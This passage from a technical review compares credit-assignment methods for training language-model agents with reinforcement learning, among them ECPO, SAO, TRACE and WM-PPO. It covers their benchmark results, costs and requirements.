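On ALFWorld, each correction improved training on its own, and combining them helped more. With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, GiGPO succeeded in 87.5% of tasks. Adding only the first correction gave 89.8%, adding only the second gave 89.6%, and the full method gave 92.7%. These are averages over three runs. On WebShop, ECPO raised the success rate from 64.6% to 71.9%. The gains were smaller with a 7-billion-parameter policy, at 1.1 points on ALFWorld and 2.3 on WebShop.

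More attempts helped too, but didn't remove the problem:

| Attempts per task, ALFWorld | GiGPO | ECPO |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71.9% | 76.6% |
| 8 | 87.5% | 92.7% |
| 10 | 90.6% | 94.5% |

The corrections add only 0.1% to the computation needed for advantages, but they require states that recur. States recur often in a household game because it has few rooms and objects. Two attempts to repair a program soon have different files and command histories, and ECPO then falls back on GRPO's equal credit.

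### One attempt per task, with a critic

The policy may change several times before the slowest attempt in a group finishes. Hou and colleagues' method, SAO, instead trains on each attempt as soon as it finishes and, like *T1*, uses a critic as the baseline.

To keep that critic accurate, they pretrained it on more data and updated it twice for every policy update. They also froze its attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, because those layers had made training unstable.

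On BeyondAIME, SAO scored 74.8%, compared with 70.8% for GRPO with the same stricter limits on policy updates. On a standard set of software bugs, SAO raised the score from 23.0% before training to 29.8%, while GRPO raised it to 27.0%.

Training on single attempts doesn't seem to explain SAO's lead over GRPO by itself. A version of SAO with the stricter limits, but apparently without the changes to the critic, scored 71.5% on BeyondAIME, less than a point above GRPO. Updating the critic once instead of twice gave 69.8%. Gaps of a point or two may be chance, but the results suggest that single-attempt training depends on a well-trained critic.

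Hou and colleagues also tried replacing the critic with the average of each problem's last eight scores. The model trained this way scored 55.3%, barely above its 53.3% before reinforcement learning. The past scores come from older versions of the policy, so their average is a weaker baseline than a fresh group average.

### Progress towards a known answer

A search agent that fails may have found most of the evidence it needed, but its outcome score is still 0. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the correct answer to look for this partial progress. After every tool call, a frozen copy of the starting model calculates the probability of the correct answer given everything in the attempt so far.

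Let $\bar\ell_k$ be the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after $k$ tool calls, and let $d_k = -\bar\ell_k + 0.1$ be the remaining gap. The credit for the next call is

$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}.$$

If a search result raises the average log-probability from −2.0 to −0.95, the gap falls from 2.1 to 1.05 and the credit is $\log 2$, or 0.69. A search that leaves the gap unchanged gets zero credit. The credits for an attempt add up to $\log(d_0/d_T)$, where $d_0$ is the initial gap and $d_T$ is the gap after all $T$ tool calls, so padding the attempt with useless searches doesn't raise the total.

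The full method is somewhat less exact. A search may just list some links, so the answer becomes predictable only after the agent opens one. TRACE therefore averages the credit over the current call and the next two, giving later calls less weight. It adds a fifth of this average to GRPO's advantage, along with some extra credit from the outcome for the last few calls. Because the progress credit doesn't depend on the score, the policy can still learn from a group of eight failures.

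On BrowseComp-Plus, a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 7.2% to 35.6% with TRACE and to 30.0% with GRPO. A 30-billion-parameter model reached 42.6% with TRACE and 36.4% with GRPO. Giving progress too much weight lowered the smaller model's score to 31.1%, close to its GRPO score. Tao and colleagues describe their controlled comparisons as single training runs, so small differences between versions mean little.

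TRACE needs no critic or continuations, only an extra pass of the frozen model over the text. But its score isn't a success probability. A page with 20 names may make the right one more predictable even if the agent can't tell which to choose. Ruling out a wrong candidate may be progress even if it barely changes the score. And because the model is frozen, the score doesn't reflect what the current policy can do with the evidence.

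The method suits questions with short, known answers. It would be harder to use for program repair, where many different patches can pass the tests and the probability of one reference patch may be weak evidence about the others. A reward for each test passed, as in *T1*, would fit that task better.

### Actions the agent didn't take

PPO gives credit only to actions the agent took. WM-PPO, by Gao and colleagues, extends this to other actions by adding a *world model*, a language model that learns to predict what the environment will return after an action. At each step, the policy proposes four actions and takes the first. The world model predicts the result of each distinct proposal, and the critic values the predicted states. The policy learns to prefer the proposal with the highest value, and the average of the four values becomes an extra training target for the critic.

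The world model has much more training data than the critic, since every step produces an observation, even in a failed attempt. But the critic still learns its values from outcomes, so predicting two situations accurately won't help if the critic can't tell them apart.

Most of the critic's comparisons were poor. In a preliminary test on ALFWorld with real next states, it ranked only 57% of 195 pairs of actions correctly. Its accuracy was 53% on the half of the pairs with the smallest gaps between its two values, and 71% on the quarter with the largest gaps.

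WM-PPO therefore sorts comparisons into three classes by the size of the gap, and weights each class by how often it has been right. To measure this, it runs three more attempts for every main attempt, branching off with a different action where possible, and checks whether the preferred action led to the better result. Late in training on ScienceWorld, the class with the largest gaps was right in 84% of the pairs whose outcomes differed. The other two classes were close to chance, so the method gave them little weight.

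The table shows average success rates over three runs. The third row uses the same branching attempts as WM-PPO, but no predictions.

| Method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 63.5% | 39.3% |
| PPO with about 40% more real steps | 83.1% | 43.8% |
| PPO with branching attempts | 78.5% | 40.8% |
| WM-PPO | 87.5% | 52.9% |

WM-PPO took 3% fewer real steps than PPO on ALFWorld and 13% more on ScienceWorld. Branching alone accounts for much of the gain on ALFWorld but very little on ScienceWorld, where the predictions seem to matter more. In one ScienceWorld run without the critic's extra target, WM-PPO with a frozen world model reached 38.7% success, about the same as PPO. On ALFWorld, the easier game, a different refinement of PPO reached 87.2% in one run without a world model, so ALFWorld doesn't separate the methods well.

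WM-PPO used 2.7 to 3.8 times as many GPU-hours as PPO for a similar number of real steps. That extra computation makes sense when interacting with the environment is slow or expensive. If computing time is scarcer, a fairer comparison would give PPO the same number of GPU-hours.

The world model also predicts less accurately when an action is meant to gather information. In the preliminary ALFWorld test, its predictions were exactly right for 99.7% of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but for only 26% of those that revealed new objects. WM-PPO also predicts only one result per action, so it can be wrong about a test run that could return any of several error messages.

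### What each method needs

Several of these methods could work together. For instance, FOCUS could select the branching points, and a score based on the known answer could assign credit between them. The requirements in the last column limit which combinations are possible for a given task.

| Method | Limit it moves | Extra cost | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching from every state | Too few outcomes per state | 200 continuations per state for a standard error of 0.05 between two states at $p = 0.5$ | Resettable environment |
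| FOCUS | Continuations spent where they help little | Continuations, plus training and running a critic | Resettable environment |
| Step scorer trained on continuations | Cost of running continuations for every new attempt | A large set of labels, and new ones as the policy changes | Resettable states while collecting labels |
| Turn-level critic | Many rounds of bootstrapping | Little beyond an ordinary critic | Turns short enough to share one credit |
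| SPPO | Many values to learn per attempt | A critic, which can be smaller than the policy | Enough attempts to average out equal credit |
| GRPO | Critic error | Several attempts per task | Both successes and failures in a group |
| ECPO | Step credit based on very few attempts | Several attempts per task, but almost no extra calculation | States that recur across attempts |
| SAO | Waiting for a group to finish | Critic pretraining and two critic updates per policy update | A critic that keeps up with the policy |
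| TRACE | No information about progress in failed attempts | One pass of a frozen model over each attempt | Short, known answers |
| WM-PPO | No values for untried actions | 2.7 to 3.8 times PPO's GPU-hours | Replayable environment with fairly predictable results |
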